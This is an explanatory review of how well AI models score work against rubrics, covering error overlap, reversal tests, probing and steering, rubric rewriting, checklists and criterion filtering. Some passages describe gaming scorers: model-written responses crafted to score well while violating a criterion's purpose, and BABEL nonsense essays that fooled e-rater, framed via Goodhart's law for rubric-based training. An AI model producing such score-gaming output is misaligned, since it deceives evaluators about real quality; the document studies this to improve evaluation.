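Although the scorers are very different, they mostly made the same mistakes. On criteria with ordered levels, the language models repeated 96.0% of Jev's most confident errors, compared with about 50% expected if the errors had been independent. For the Decider, the figure was 86.5%, compared with an expected 48%. Some of these errors may be defensible verdicts. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on data with several human raters, 62 were on responses the raters had disagreed about.

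Peng and colleagues call the overlap between the errors of their three strongest models surprisingly low, at 16.1% for research reports and 20.6% for coding sessions. But if overlap means the mistakes two models share as a proportion of all the mistakes either makes, independent errors at the models' accuracies would give only about 4% and 7%. On that definition, the models share more mistakes than chance would produce, although some of the overlap must come from criteria that are difficult for any scorer.

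An AI scorer can apply a criterion exactly as written and still disagree with human markers, who often follow conventions that the text leaves out. On ELLIPSE, the essays by English learners on which Kucia and colleagues found AI marking too harsh, human raters put 36.3% of scores at the top two levels. Neither Jev nor any of the three language models put more than 4.2% there. The raters had the collection's own instructions, while the AI scorers had Rao and Callison-Burch's version of the rubric. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest unstated conventions as a possible cause, but they did not test this by adding them to the rubric. This explanation doesn't fit the Decider, which in one of its settings matched the human label 51.0% of the time from the same text, almost as often as a human rater did (51.4%). Nearly half of the human scores also fell halfway between two levels, and the researchers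 rounded them up, which makes every scorer look harsher.

### Predicting the verdict from the criterion alone

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, extended the idea of a blind baseline. They had Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, score four other models' answers to HealthBench's medical questions. They then trained a classifier to predict Qwen's verdicts from the wording of the criterion, without the question or the answer. On criteria not used in training, the classifier's balanced accuracy was 80% to 88%, depending on which model had written the answers.

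Bagaria and colleagues worry that a criterion's wording may influence the verdict independently of the response. This is possible, but the classifier's results do not show it, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Nearly every response to the street question will recommend something, but almost none will give the takings of shops in three similar towns. A perfect scorer's verdicts on those two criteria would be just as easy to predict. The criteria that Qwen judged unmet were longer on average, as expected if longer criteria demand more.

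Borgohain and Mariathas found that doctors' verdicts on HealthBench also vary from criterion to criterion, so those verdicts must be partly predictable too. A fair comparison would train a second classifier on doctors' verdicts about the same answers. There would be reason to suspect the AI scorer only if the second classifier predicted the doctors' verdicts less well than the first predicted Qwen's.

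### Reversing the response or the criterion

Bagaria and colleagues recognised that difficulty could explain the classifier's success, so they also tested whether the verdict changed when it should. They took 500 HealthBench conversations with one criterion each. Another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote one answer to meet the criterion and one to violate it, and the researchers checked the pairs by hand. Qwen2.5-7B then scored both answers separately. A scorer that applies the criterion should say "met" for the first and "not met" for the second. For the 493 usable pairs, the results were:

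| Verdicts on the two answers | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 186 | 37.7% |
| Wrong both times | 88 | 17.8% |
| "Met" both times | 107 | 21.7% |
| "Not met" both times | 112 | 22.7% |

A scorer that tossed a coin would judge both answers correctly in 25% of pairs. Adding up the rows shows that Qwen correctly judged 59% of the answers written to meet the criterion and 60% of those written to violate it. If its mistakes were independent, it would judge both answers correctly in 36% of pairs, which is almost exactly the observed rate. So the model was poor at the task rather than repeating a fixed verdict for each criterion, and in more than a sixth of pairs it preferred the wrong answer.

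The set-up may be partly to blame. Despite the manual check, Mistral-7B may have written some answers that did not clearly meet or violate the criterion. The researchers also ran the models at a temperature of 1.0, which adds a good deal of randomness to each verdict.

In the other experiment, Bagaria and colleagues kept the answer and used Mistral-7B to reverse the criterion. Qwen's verdict changed as it should for only 16.8% of answers by a Gemma model and 32.2% of answers by a Llama model. These figures look even worse, but they are harder to interpret because in nearly all the remaining cases, 99% for Gemma and 95% for Llama, Qwen's verdict was "not met" for both the original and the reversed criterion.

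A scorer can be right to mark both a criterion and its reversed version "not met". If "explains how shops would receive deliveries" is reversed to "does not explain how shops would receive deliveries", every response meets exactly one of the two. But if it is reversed to "argues that shops can manage without deliveries", a response that never mentions deliveries meets neither. The result could therefore reflect weak answers and reversed criteria that are not strict negations, as well as a scorer that marks almost everything "not met".

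The evidence on stronger models is mostly indirect. If a scorer is equally accurate on met and unmet criteria and its mistakes are independent, the probability that it gets both answers in a pair right is its balanced accuracy squared. RuVerBench's results on research reports imply a probability of about 27% for Llama 3.1 8B (which is close to Qwen2.5-7B in size and age), 78% for the more recent Qwen3.5-9B, and 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These estimates come from a different task, but they suggest that Bagaria's result applies mainly to old, small models.

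*Agreement Without Alignment* includes a small direct check, in which five AI scorers, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, each rated 15 pairs of clearly good and clearly bad responses before the main experiment. A scorer could take part in the experiment only if it never preferred the bad response and scored the two responses equally in at most one pair. All five eventually passed, GPT-6 Luna only after the researchers raised its reasoning setting. Because scorers had to pass to be included, the check cannot be used to estimate how often such models fail, and performance on easy pairs is a poor guide to performance on borderline ones. A better reversal test would use strong models, strict negations and answers that differ in only one respect.

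### What a scorer's explanations reveal

Another way to find out which criteria a model uses is to prompt it to list them. In *Unveiling Scoring Processes*, Wu, Saraf and colleagues (2025) had language models score students' written answers to science tasks and write out the rubrics they were using. The models' rubrics differed notably from the human ones. The researchers concluded that models often take shortcuts and skip the deeper reasoning that human markers look for. In the street essay, a comparable shortcut would be to reward Ben for including numbers without checking whether they support his reasons. The models scored more accurately when they were given good analytic rubrics that reflected human reasoning.

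The improvement is good evidence that the models responded to the rubrics. The rubrics the models wrote are weaker evidence of how they had scored before, because a model can produce a plausible rubric on request whether or not it has been following one. Giving a model's rubric to human markers would test this. If the rubric describes the model's scoring accurately, the markers' scores should be closer to the model's than when they use the official rubric.

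Rubrics written by models can also be vaguer than human ones. *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026), a paper on scoring short answers, compares two rubrics for a German biology task in which students ask scientific questions about the colours and patterns of guppies. In the human rubric, one level requires one question that refers to differences between individuals or sexes, and the next requires at least two. The generated rubric separates the same levels by describing the weaker questions as less precise and less deep, so a marker has to decide how much precision is enough. One task isn't enough to tell how common this is. The human rubric also has a weakness, since it rewards a second question however poor it is.

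*Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025) describes measuring how similar models' explanations of individual scores are to people's. The method turns each explanation into a list of numbers and compares the lists using cosine similarity. This can detect whether two explanations discuss the same things, but not whether the reasons in either one led to the score.

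*Agreement Without Alignment* describes a case in which an AI scorer's verdict contradicted its own explanation. One HealthBench criterion, C31, passes a response only if it does *not* ask the user for more information. In a test of this criterion, an invented user asks where to collect a document and mentions that the place is "Desk Azure". The response that should fail asks which desk it is and what the document is. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that this response should fail because it asks follow-up questions. But its verdict was that the response met the criterion, and it added in brackets, "meaning it fails the rubric requirement". GPT-6 Luna, on its lowest reasoning setting, also passed the response but gave no explanation.

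The paper describes Haiku's reasoning as right and its verdict as inverted. It also describes the explanation as coming before the verdict, but in the output it reprints, the verdict comes first. The model was running without a separate reasoning step, so the explanation could not have guided the verdict and may only be an attempt to justify it. The explanation still shows that the model could recognise a follow-up question and apply the criterion to it. The model failed to turn a "no" about the response into a "no" in the answer field, where "met" meant that something was absent.

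An agreement figure would not distinguish this error from a failure to read the response, although the two need different remedies. Reading the scorer's explanations can help researchers tell them apart, but GPT-6 Luna returned only a number, so nobody can tell which kind of error occurred.

### Looking inside the model

A model's explanation of its score is also generated text, and it may not describe the calculation behind the score. *Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026) examined that calculation directly in 25 *base models*, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The models scored 75 short answers, emails and essays from BESTEP, a Taiwanese test of university students' English. Human raters had given each response an overall score.

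Each layer of a language model represents every token it reads as a long list of numbers, called *activations*. The researchers recorded the activations just before the model wrote its score. They then trained a simple formula to predict the human score from these activations, a method called *probing*. For each response, they fitted the formula to all the other responses of the same type and used it to predict the score of the one left out.

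At the best layer, the formula explained on average 77% of the variance in human scores for essays, 63% for emails and 43% for short answers. To check that this was not luck, the researchers repeated the procedure with the human scores shuffled 1,000 times. All 25 models did better than chance on essays, 22 did on emails, and only nine did on short answers. The models' activations therefore contained information about the quality of the longer responses, but that information did not necessarily affect the score, and about a third of the predictive power had typically been lost by the last layer.

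Next, to find out how the models represented separate criteria, Huang and colleagues took 26 good responses and had a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, damage one quality at a time, such as grammar or vocabulary. Two trained raters compared each of the 104 damaged versions with its original and correctly identified the damaged quality every time. For each criterion, the researchers then subtracted the average activations of the damaged versions from those of the originals to get a *direction*.

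Real activations contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If good essays average (4, 2) and the same essays with damaged grammar average (3, 2), the direction for grammar is (1, 0). If damaging vocabulary instead gives (4, 1), the direction for vocabulary is (0, 1), which is unrelated to the grammar direction. In the real models, the similarity between the grammar and vocabulary directions was 0.49, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Grammar and the relevance of the argument were almost unrelated, at −0.10. The models represented the criteria partly separately for emails and essays, but not for short answers.

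The last step, *steering*, tests whether a direction affects the score. The researchers added a direction to the activations while the model read a damaged response, and measured how the score changed. To detect small changes, they used the expected score, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by the probability the model gave to each. For example, if a model gives probabilities of 20% to a score of 3, 50% to a 4 and 30% to a 5, the expected score is 4.1.

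If a model treats grammar as a quality of its own, adding the grammar direction should help an essay with damaged grammar more than adding the vocabulary direction does. For five of the six criteria, the matching direction raised the score by an average of 0.17 to 0.36 points, but a mismatched direction raised it almost as much. Across all comparisons, the matching direction was better by only 0.0074 points on scales that go up to 5 or 6, a difference of less than 2% of the effect of steering.

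Huang and colleagues conclude that the criteria share one main control. The best support comes from a test in which they removed from each criterion's direction the part it shared with the others. The remaining part no longer raised the score, so most of the steering effect came from something like a general sense of better writing. Adding the spelling and punctuation direction raised scores more than adding any other, which suggests that these models relied heavily on the surface of the text.

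The 0.0074-point difference alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because the experiment measured only the *overall* score, and a scorer with perfectly separate criteria could produce the same result. For example, a scorer might judge grammar and vocabulary separately and add the results. Steering on grammar might raise its total by 0.3 points and steering on vocabulary by 0.2, whichever quality is damaged. The matching direction would then lead by 0.1 on essays with damaged grammar and trail by 0.1 on essays with damaged vocabulary, so its average advantage would be zero.

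The small difference is evidence against the idea that the model scores like a rubric with a maximum for each row. Under such a rubric, an otherwise good essay with damaged vocabulary would already have nearly full marks for grammar, so steering on grammar should have added little. A more direct experiment would ask the model for separate grammar and vocabulary scores, steer on grammar, and see whether the vocabulary score changed too.

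The models also differ from those that schools and developers would normally use. The largest had about 10 billion parameters, and none had been trained to follow a rubric in its instructions. The typical model's scores had a correlation of only 0.41 with human scores. Among the seven models with correlations of at least 0.6, the matching direction's advantage was still just 0.011 points, but even these were weak scorers. Each direction is based on only 5 to 12 pairs of responses. The resulting noise probably hides some of the difference between criteria, since the advantage grew to 0.065 points for the quarter of directions that the researchers could measure most reliably.

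A shared control might also be a halo effect that the models learned from human judgements. The 75 responses have no human scores for separate criteria, so Huang and colleagues could not compare the models' pattern with a human one. A copied halo effect would make the models more like human markers, but their criterion scores would be no more informative.

Test providers can keep criteria partly separate by controlling how a model's measurements are combined. Huang and colleagues describe how the Duolingo English Test divides writing into several parts and lets each measurement from a language model count towards only one of them. A mistaken vocabulary measurement then can't affect the part of the score reserved for grammar. But if the vocabulary measurement actually reflects a general impression of the essay, that impression still counts towards the total as vocabulary.

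## What happens when a rubric is made more precise for an AI scorer

When an AI scorer blurs criteria together or accepts half of what a criterion requires, the developer can try to make the rubric more precise by having the model score each criterion separately, adding examples, rewriting vague clauses, turning the rubric into a checklist, or dropping the criteria that cause trouble. Any of these changes may affect how closely AI scorers agree with each other, how closely they agree with people, or both. Inter-model agreement is easy to measure because it needs no human scores, but a developer who tracks only that figure can't tell whether a change has brought the AI scorers closer to human judgment.

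### Scoring one criterion at a time

In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) tested several rubric changes using GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, both from 2024, as scorers. For one dataset, on how well language models follow instructions, three experts read five models' answers to each of 50 instructions. They gave each answer a holistic score from 1 to 5 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether every chapter in a list had a description.

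Huynh and colleagues gave the AI scorers the same rubrics and measured agreement with *Kendall's tau*. The statistic is the share of answer pairs that two scorers put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, adjusted for ties.

| How the AI scorers worked | GPT-4o and people | Llama 3.1 and people | GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria in one call | 0.167 | 0.166 | 0.193 |
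| One call per criterion | 0.464 | 0.445 | 0.674 |
| One call per criterion, with examples | 0.471 | 0.426 | 0.662 |
| One holistic score | 0.536 | 0.470 | 0.752 |
| One holistic score, with examples | 0.585 | 0.578 | 0.724 |

When the models answered all the questions in one call, they leaned heavily towards "yes". Asking each question in a separate call nearly tripled the models' agreement with people and more than tripled their agreement with each other.

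The holistic scores agreed best with people, but the comparison gives them an advantage. If tau was calculated on single verdicts, as the paper's description implies, each human verdict can only be "yes" or "no", so many pairs are tied. Tau then can't exceed √(2p(1 − p)), where p is the share of human verdicts that are "yes". The limit is 0.71 if half of them are "yes" and 0.57 if 80% are. This limit doesn't apply to agreement between the two models, because Huynh and colleagues used the probability each model gave to "yes" as a graded score. The difference between 0.674 and 0.464 is therefore weak evidence that the models agree with each other more than with people. The evidence for the gain from separate calls is stronger, because the limit is the same for both procedures.

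Separate calls made less difference on three sets of American school essays, scored on 13 criteria in all. On one set, GPT-4o's agreement with human scorers on word choice rose from 0.439 with all the criteria in one call to 0.452 with separate calls. On another, its agreement on content fell from 0.652 to 0.610. With separate calls, the two models agreed more closely with each other on 8 of the 13 criteria and less closely on the other 5.

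*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) examines a problem that can arise when a single call scores several criteria. In *rubric interference*, the verdict on one criterion changes with the other criteria in the request. When Qwen3-32B scored HealthBench answers, 11% of its verdicts differed between separate and joint scoring, and only 36% of answers got the same verdict on every criterion. Because each answer had up to ten criteria, changes to 11% of verdicts were enough to affect most answers. Random variation can't be the main cause, because the models repeated at least 98% of their verdicts when the researchers ran the same evaluation again. On scientific questions scored from 0 to 4, the average change grew from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight.

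The study has no human labels for these verdicts, but it compares them with GPT-4.1's. Agreement with GPT-4.1 was slightly higher for Qwen3-32B when it scored separately (83.0%) than when it scored jointly (81.5%), but lower for the smaller Qwen3-8B (72.9% against 77.3%). The researchers then trained both models to give the same verdicts in joint scoring as they gave separately. Qwen3-8B became more consistent, but its joint verdicts agreed less with GPT-4.1's than before, at 73.1%.

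One possible reason is that the other criteria sometimes provide useful context. For example, a scorer that is also given the criterion "considers access for disabled residents" may correctly interpret the one on deliveries as covering only goods going to shops. Scoring each criterion in a separate call, the default in Rao and Callison-Burch's Autorubric, also doesn't rule out a halo effect, just as using separate markers didn't in Western Australia.

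### Adding context and examples

For the essays, Huynh and colleagues also tried separate calls that included background from the original marking instructions and three scored essays (one strong, one middling and one weak). GPT-4o's agreement with people rose on all 13 criteria. For word choice in the argumentative essays, it rose from 0.452 to 0.554.

With Llama 3.1, however, agreement with people about word choice fell from 0.547 to 0.507 on the same essays, and it also fell for organisation and sentence fluency. Yet agreement between the two models about word choice rose from 0.616 to 0.639. A developer who used Llama 3.1 and had no human scores would have taken this rise for an improvement.

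The experiment can't separate the effect of the background from the effect of the examples. For instruction following, the examples barely helped with criterion scores. Each instruction has its own list of questions, so the examples showed the models how to answer different questions from the ones they were given. An example essay on the same topic, scored with the same rubric, is much closer to the task.

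In the physics study by Tang and colleagues, giving GPT-4o one example of an answer that had received full marks sharply reduced its agreement with the instructors on middling answers. For these answers, the ICC across the four instructors and GPT-4o was between 0.77 and 0.90 without the example and between −0.09 and 0.14 with it. Agreement stayed high for very good and very bad answers.

The errors went in both directions. The instructors gave one student an average of 14.5 points out of 20, while GPT-4o gave the same work 9 to 13 points without the example and only 3 to 6 with it. Another student got 6.75 from the instructors, while GPT-4o gave that answer less than 10 without the example and up to 15.75 with it. An example of a perfect answer doesn't show how many points a half-correct one should earn. With only ten answers, the size of the effect is uncertain, but examples from across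 the scale are safer than a perfect answer alone.

### Rewriting the clauses that scorers dispute

If five AI scorers disagree about a clause, the clause may have more than one reasonable meaning. Sangdo Han and Moonsoo Kim based a procedure on this idea in *Agreement Without Alignment*, using Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite as scorers.

The procedure uses no human scores. An editor model, also Claude Opus 5.5, first splits the rubric into small criteria. All five scorers apply these to a practice set of responses and briefly explain their verdicts. A program calculates how often each of the ten pairs of scorers disagrees about each criterion and selects the most disputed criteria, up to five and never more than half the list. The editor then reads the responses the scorers disagreed on, along with the scorers' reasons, and rewrites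 each selected criterion once. If the practice set contains both responses that all five scorers passed and responses that all five failed, the program attaches some of them as examples.

Almost any edit that adds examples might raise agreement, so Han and Kim included a control. The same editor, following the same instructions, rewrote an equal number of clauses chosen at random from those the program had not selected. They ran the tests on three collections with human labels: SummEval (summaries of news articles), HealthBench, and USR (replies in conversations). The tests took 129,770 scoring requests.

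The inter-model agreement figures are Krippendorff's alpha. The human agreement figures compare the five scorers' combined result with human labels. Each collection uses a different statistic for this, so these figures can be compared only within a collection.

| Collection and measure | Original rubric | Disputed clauses rewritten | Other clauses rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, inter-model agreement | 0.577 | 0.646 | 0.572 |
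| SummEval, agreement with experts | 0.501 | 0.494 | 0.516 |
| HealthBench, inter-model agreement | 0.375 | 0.362 | 0.359 |
| HealthBench, agreement with doctors | 0.681 | 0.659 | 0.665 |
| USR, inter-model agreement | 0.659 | 0.685 | 0.678 |
| USR, agreement with human raters | 0.730 | 0.735 | 0.748 |

On SummEval, rewriting the disputed clauses raised alpha by 0.069 (95% confidence interval 0.046 to 0.092). Rewriting other clauses did not, so disagreement was a good guide to which clauses the models read differently. Agreement rose slightly more among the three smaller models, each from a different company, than among the three Claude models, which come from the same company as the editor.

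Agreement with experts changed by −0.007, with an interval from −0.037 to 0.021. This rules out a large improvement, but a small one would have been hard to detect because averaging five scorers already cancels most of their random errors. By the standard formula for averages, raising agreement among the scorers from 0.577 to 0.646 raises the reliability of a five-scorer average only from about 0.87 to 0.90. If the scorers measured the same thing as before with less noise, agreement with experts would rise from 0.501 to roughly 0.51. A developer who uses a single scorer could see a larger increase in agreement with experts, perhaps 6% instead of 2%.

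The SummEval result also depends on only six clauses, each of which the editor rewrote once. The confidence intervals account for the choice of summaries, but not for the choice of clauses or for variation between rewrites. A second run of the editor might have produced wording that suited the experts better or worse.

On HealthBench, neither agreement among the scorers nor agreement with doctors clearly changed. Agreement with doctors fell by 0.023, but this was not statistically significant after Han and Kim corrected for multiple tests. They had edited only 5 of 34 criteria, covering 15% of the test items, so alpha on those items would have had to rise by roughly 0.33 for overall alpha to rise by 0.05, the smallest effect they had decided in advance to count. On USR, alpha rose by 0.027, which was below that threshold, and agreement with people hardly changed. The scorers had already agreed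 well on several USR qualities, so there was little room for improvement.

### How a rewrite can settle on the wrong reading

A procedure without human labels can reveal that a clause has two readings, but not which one the human markers use. Suppose five AI scorers judge whether 100 essays contain evidence, and in 20 of the essays the only facts are irrelevant to the argument. Three scorers accept these facts as evidence, but the other two and the teachers don't. Everyone agrees on the other 80 essays.

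| | Two AI scorers agree | AI scorers match the teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Original clause | 88% | 88% |
| Rewritten to say "any fact" | 100% | 80% |
| Rewritten to say "any relevant fact" | 100% | 100% |

Both rewrites make the scorers agree perfectly with each other. The first lowers their agreement with the teachers, because the two scorers that had been right now make the majority's mistake. If the editor picks the teachers' reading no more often than the scorers already did, the gains and losses cancel out over many clauses. Much as on SummEval, the scorers would then agree more with each other but no more with people.

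The control results weakly support the same conclusion. On all three collections, agreement with people was lower after Han and Kim's editor rewrote the disputed clauses than after it rewrote the others, but every confidence interval included zero. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear clauses, then using a small set of human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses mean.

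Using a language model to expand a rubric's criteria can also do harm. Han and Kim cite results from Sharma and colleagues' ResearchRubrics benchmark, where concrete examples improved AI scorers' agreement with people but criteria expanded by a language model reduced it. A model asked to expand "explains how shops would receive deliveries" might add times, routes and parking, and a good answer that covered only times and routes would then fail. In Han and Kim's own experiment, a simple rewrite of the whole rubric changed agreement with people by less than 0.01 on every collection. They had forbidden the editor to add anything new to what the rubric measured, which may be why the rewrite did no harm.

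### Locking the rubric into a checklist

Another approach is to interpret the rubric once and then prevent any further interpretation. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Rulers that does this. A language model first turns the rubric into a checklist of about 20 items, which the system reuses unchanged for every response. The scorer then gives each item 0, 1 or 2 and, where the criterion allows it, supports its judgements with quotations that a program checks against the text. Finally, a statistical formula based on 200 human-scored responses converts the results to the human scale.

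On 7,421 school essays from ASAP 2.0, GPT-4o-mini produced these levels of agreement with human markers:

| Method | QWK |
|---|---|
| One score directly from the rubric | 0.458 |
| The same, adjusted with 200 human scores | 0.541 |
| Rulers without the locked checklist | 0.677 |
| Rulers without quoted evidence | 0.683 |
| Rulers without matching the spread of human scores | 0.657 |
| Full Rulers | 0.708 |

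Adjusting a direct score closes only a third of the gap, so Hong and colleagues conclude that the checklist and quotations matter too. They probably do, but the comparison is uneven. Direct scoring gives the formula one number per essay, while Rulers gives it separate scores for several qualities and signs of the model's uncertainty. The formula can then use the 200 human scores to estimate how much weight people give each quality. A fairer control would give the formula ordinary criterion scores, without locking or quotations.

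Removing the locked checklist lowered agreement by 0.031, less than that version's margin of error of about 0.045. But agreement fell on all four of the paper's datasets, so locking seems to help a little. Rulers also depends on enough human scores. On a collection of summaries with only 50 human scores, it reached 0.281, compared with 0.362 for adjusted direct scoring.

Rulers has no safeguard against an initial misreading of the rubric. If the model writes a checklist that counts any statistic as evidence, every essay is scored with the same error, and the scores still look stable. Similarly, the quotation check confirms that the quoted words appear in the essay, but not that they support the verdict, so an irrelevant traffic count would pass.

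*AutoSCORE*, by Wang, Ding and colleagues, uses a simpler version of the same idea. One model extracts the parts of an answer that the rubric mentions into a list, and a second model uses the list to score the answer. For a science question about stretching plastic, the list records whether the student drew a valid conclusion and which improvements to the experiment they proposed. The researchers wrote the templates for these lists by hand.

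The results depended on the rubric. Llama 3.1 70B's agreement with human markers rose from 0.428 to 0.575 on essays but fell from 0.704 to 0.660 on a biology task that required little more than counting correct points. Simple counting left little room for improvement, and mistakes in the extraction step could carry over into the score. Whether agreement rose or fell also depended on the statistic. For GPT-4o on essays, QWK rose from 0.251 to 0.344, but exact agreement fell slightly, from 28.0% to 26.9%, although the paper's text describes this as an increase of 26.9%.

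When Hong and colleagues tested AutoSCORE on other tasks, it did worse than direct scoring in 12 of 16 combinations of dataset and model. They were promoting a rival system, and AutoSCORE may need hand-written templates suited to the task. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an extra step will help on a new rubric. Neither paper reports whether different models agreed more closely under the new procedure.

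### Varying the level of detail

The physics study compared a broad rubric with a detailed one. In the first round, four instructors and GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 3 on each of six skills, judging each skill across the whole solution. In the second round, they used a checklist that awarded points for specific steps in each part of the problem.

The instructors' ICC rose from 0.88 to 0.94. With GPT-4o as a fifth rater, the ICC was 0.89 in the first round and 0.90 to 0.92 in the second, when the model had no example. Tang and colleagues conclude that the checklist improved consistency. But six of the ten possible pairs of raters consist of two instructors. Separating out those six gives a rough estimate of GPT-4o's agreement with a single instructor, about 0.90 in the first round and 0.84 to 0.89 in the second. The checklist may therefore have improved agreement only among the instructors.

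Even the instructors' improvement is uncertain, because each round used a different set of ten answers. The most striking change was on middling answers, where their ICC rose from 0.28 to 0.89, but the 0.28 comes from only three answers. The result would be much clearer if the same instructors scored one set of answers with both rubrics, some weeks apart and in random order.

### Dropping the criteria on which models disagree

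A developer can also treat disagreement as a reason to delete a criterion. A strict rule would keep a criterion only if all the scorers agreed on every response. If three scorers each make independent mistakes 5% of the time, all three agree on any one response 86% of the time, but on all of ten responses only 21% of the time. The rule would therefore delete nearly four out of five clear criteria.

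Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, use a less strict rule. They estimate how often the scorers will all agree on a criterion, and keep the criterion if the estimate is above a chosen threshold. The estimate is the number of responses with unanimous verdicts plus 1, divided by the total number of responses plus 2, so a criterion with unanimous verdicts on 17 of 20 responses gets 18 ÷ 22, or 0.82. On JudgmentBench, one benchmark with human labels, the filter raised kappa between AI scorers and people from 0.604 to 0.743.

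This large rise could have happened without the scorers getting better. Suppose an AI scorer is right 95% of the time on 80 clear criteria and 60% of the time on 20 disputed ones. Its overall accuracy is 88%. Deleting the 20 disputed criteria raises that to 95%, even if its verdicts on the other 80 stay the same.

Deleting criteria can make a rubric better or worse, depending on what they measured. AI scorers will probably agree on whether an answer recommends closing the street but disagree on whether its reasons are convincing. Deleting the criterion about reasons would make scores more reliable but less valid, as in the earlier example of the school that dropped argument and kept organisation. But if the criterion was so muddled that the verdicts meant nothing, the rubric loses little.

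Chen and colleagues acknowledge that scorers may consistently apply a criterion that experts don't endorse, and that their method can't recover a quality missing from the original list. The kappa on JudgmentBench can't show whether the filter removed important criteria, because it covers only those that remain. To test this directly, experts could rate the importance of each deleted criterion without knowing that the filter had removed it. Researchers could also compare experts' overall rankings of the responses with the total scores before and after filtering.

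They also select criteria for how well they separate AI systems. As in comparative judgement, the measure of information is based on p(1 − p), where p is now the probability that a system meets the criterion. On one set of financial tasks, with the best selection, 49 criteria reproduced the ranking from the full list as closely as 131 randomly chosen ones did, which can save a great deal of money. However, the measure gives very little value to a criterion that 98% of systems meet, since it hardly affects the ranking. If that criterion checks for a warning about a dangerous drug combination, a hospital would want to know which systems fail it.

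### Using human preferences to repair a rubric

*PReMISE* uses people's choices between paired AI responses to decide which criteria to keep. A language model first lists 5 to 15 differences between the two responses in each pair, and the system merges the resulting criteria into a short list. On one dataset, this reduced 3,151 criteria to 20. The researchers then drop any criterion on which the preferred response doesn't usually score higher. For example, they would drop length if people chose the longer response only about half the time, even if many pairs differed in length.

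This selection raised how often AI scorers picked the response people preferred from 65.0% to 68.6%, where guessing would give 50%. The gain is modest, but unlike a rise in agreement between models, it means the scorers predicted people's choices better. The selection also reproduces people's faults, such as a bias towards elegant prose.

A second repair changes the wording of the criteria. The researchers had one model write responses meant to score well on a criterion while violating its purpose, and another check whether they did. They then revised the criteria, for instance by capping the score or naming something that should earn no credit. The share of these responses that still deceived the scorer fell from 46.4% to 36.0%. Alpha among three AI scorers went from 0.531 to 0.519, so a developer who judged the new wording by alpha alone would have seen no reason to adopt it.

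The same paper compared six methods of producing rubrics. AI scorers agreed with each other most when they used rubrics from AgentEval, with an alpha of 0.58, but rubrics from Auto-Rubric best predicted people's preferences.

### When precision has helped

Making a rubric more precise has most reliably improved an AI scorer's agreement with people when the added detail showed how people apply the rubric. The three scored essays in Huynh's experiment did this for GPT-4o, as did the 200 human scores in Rulers and the preferences in *PReMISE*. The information also has to fit the task. Examples from other instructions helped little, and a single perfect answer misled GPT-4o about middling ones.

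Separate calls are the main exception, since they need no human scores. They helped greatly when a model was answering "yes" to nearly everything in a long list, but much less on essays with four or five criteria. The models in these experiments are mostly small or from 2024, and interference may affect stronger models less. Scoring the same responses in separate calls and in a single call would show whether the verdicts differ, but only human labels can show which set is better.

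Adding structure to a rubric has made little difference to agreement, or reduced it, where the rubric was already simple, as in the biology task. It is also unlikely to help much where people disagree among themselves. In Huynh's instruction-following data, GPT-4o's agreement with the experts' average holistic score was 0.792 when all three experts gave the same score, 0.559 when two did, and 0.220 when all three scores differed. Clearer wording might help the experts agree, but only if they also use the new version, and Huynh and colleagues changed the rubric only for the models.

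A rewrite or filter applied without human input can make AI scorers more uniform, but it doesn't show whether they apply the criterion people intended. The teachers could settle the disputed clause about evidence by deciding whether an irrelevant fact should count and adding one essay to illustrate their decision.

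## What happens when rubric scores become a target

A rubric that omits part of the construct can still rank essays correctly, as long as nobody writes for the rubric. Suppose the school deletes the evidence row and scores the street essay on organisation alone. Suppose also that the quality of each part, evidence and organisation, grows with the square root of the hours a student spends on it, so the first hours help most, and that the essay's real quality is the sum of the two. Amira has 8 hours and Ben has 12.

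| | Hours on organisation | Hours on evidence | Score | Real quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 6 | 6 | 2.45 | 4.90 |
| Amira, before she sees the rubric | 4 | 4 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Amira, writing for the rubric | 8 | 0 | 2.83 | 2.83 |

When both students divide their time evenly, Ben correctly gets the higher score. When Amira moves all her time to organisation, her essay gets 29% worse, but her score rises by 41% and passes Ben's. The rubric has the same gap in both cases, but the gap affects the ranking only after Amira shifts her time.

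This is an instance of *Goodhart's law*, the principle, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, that a measure becomes a worse guide once people have a reason to raise it. Torrance had a similar worry about "criteria compliance" in colleges. Training a language model on rubric scores tests a rubric much harder than students do, because the training process tries many thousands of responses and reinforces those that score well.

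### Nonsense essays and earlier scoring software

People could exploit gaps in older essay-scoring programs. ETS's e-rater relied on features such as grammatical errors, word length and rare vocabulary. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) describes a 2001 study in which experts tried to trick it. They found it easier to get scores that were too high than too low, and repeating the same paragraphs over and over was enough to inflate a score.

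The best-known attack used BABEL, a program that turns a few keywords into grammatical nonsense full of rare words. Given "snow" and "holidays", it produced sentences such as "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?" Les Perelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried its essays on several scoring platforms, including e-rater, which supplied one of the two scores for each essay in a major US graduate admissions test. Perelman reports in *BABEL Generator* that they got high scores on all of them. Business Insider's *This Software Can Write A Grade-A College Paper* mentions a BABEL essay that got 5.4 out of 6 from MY Access!, a writing tutor that shared its scoring technology with a business school admissions test.

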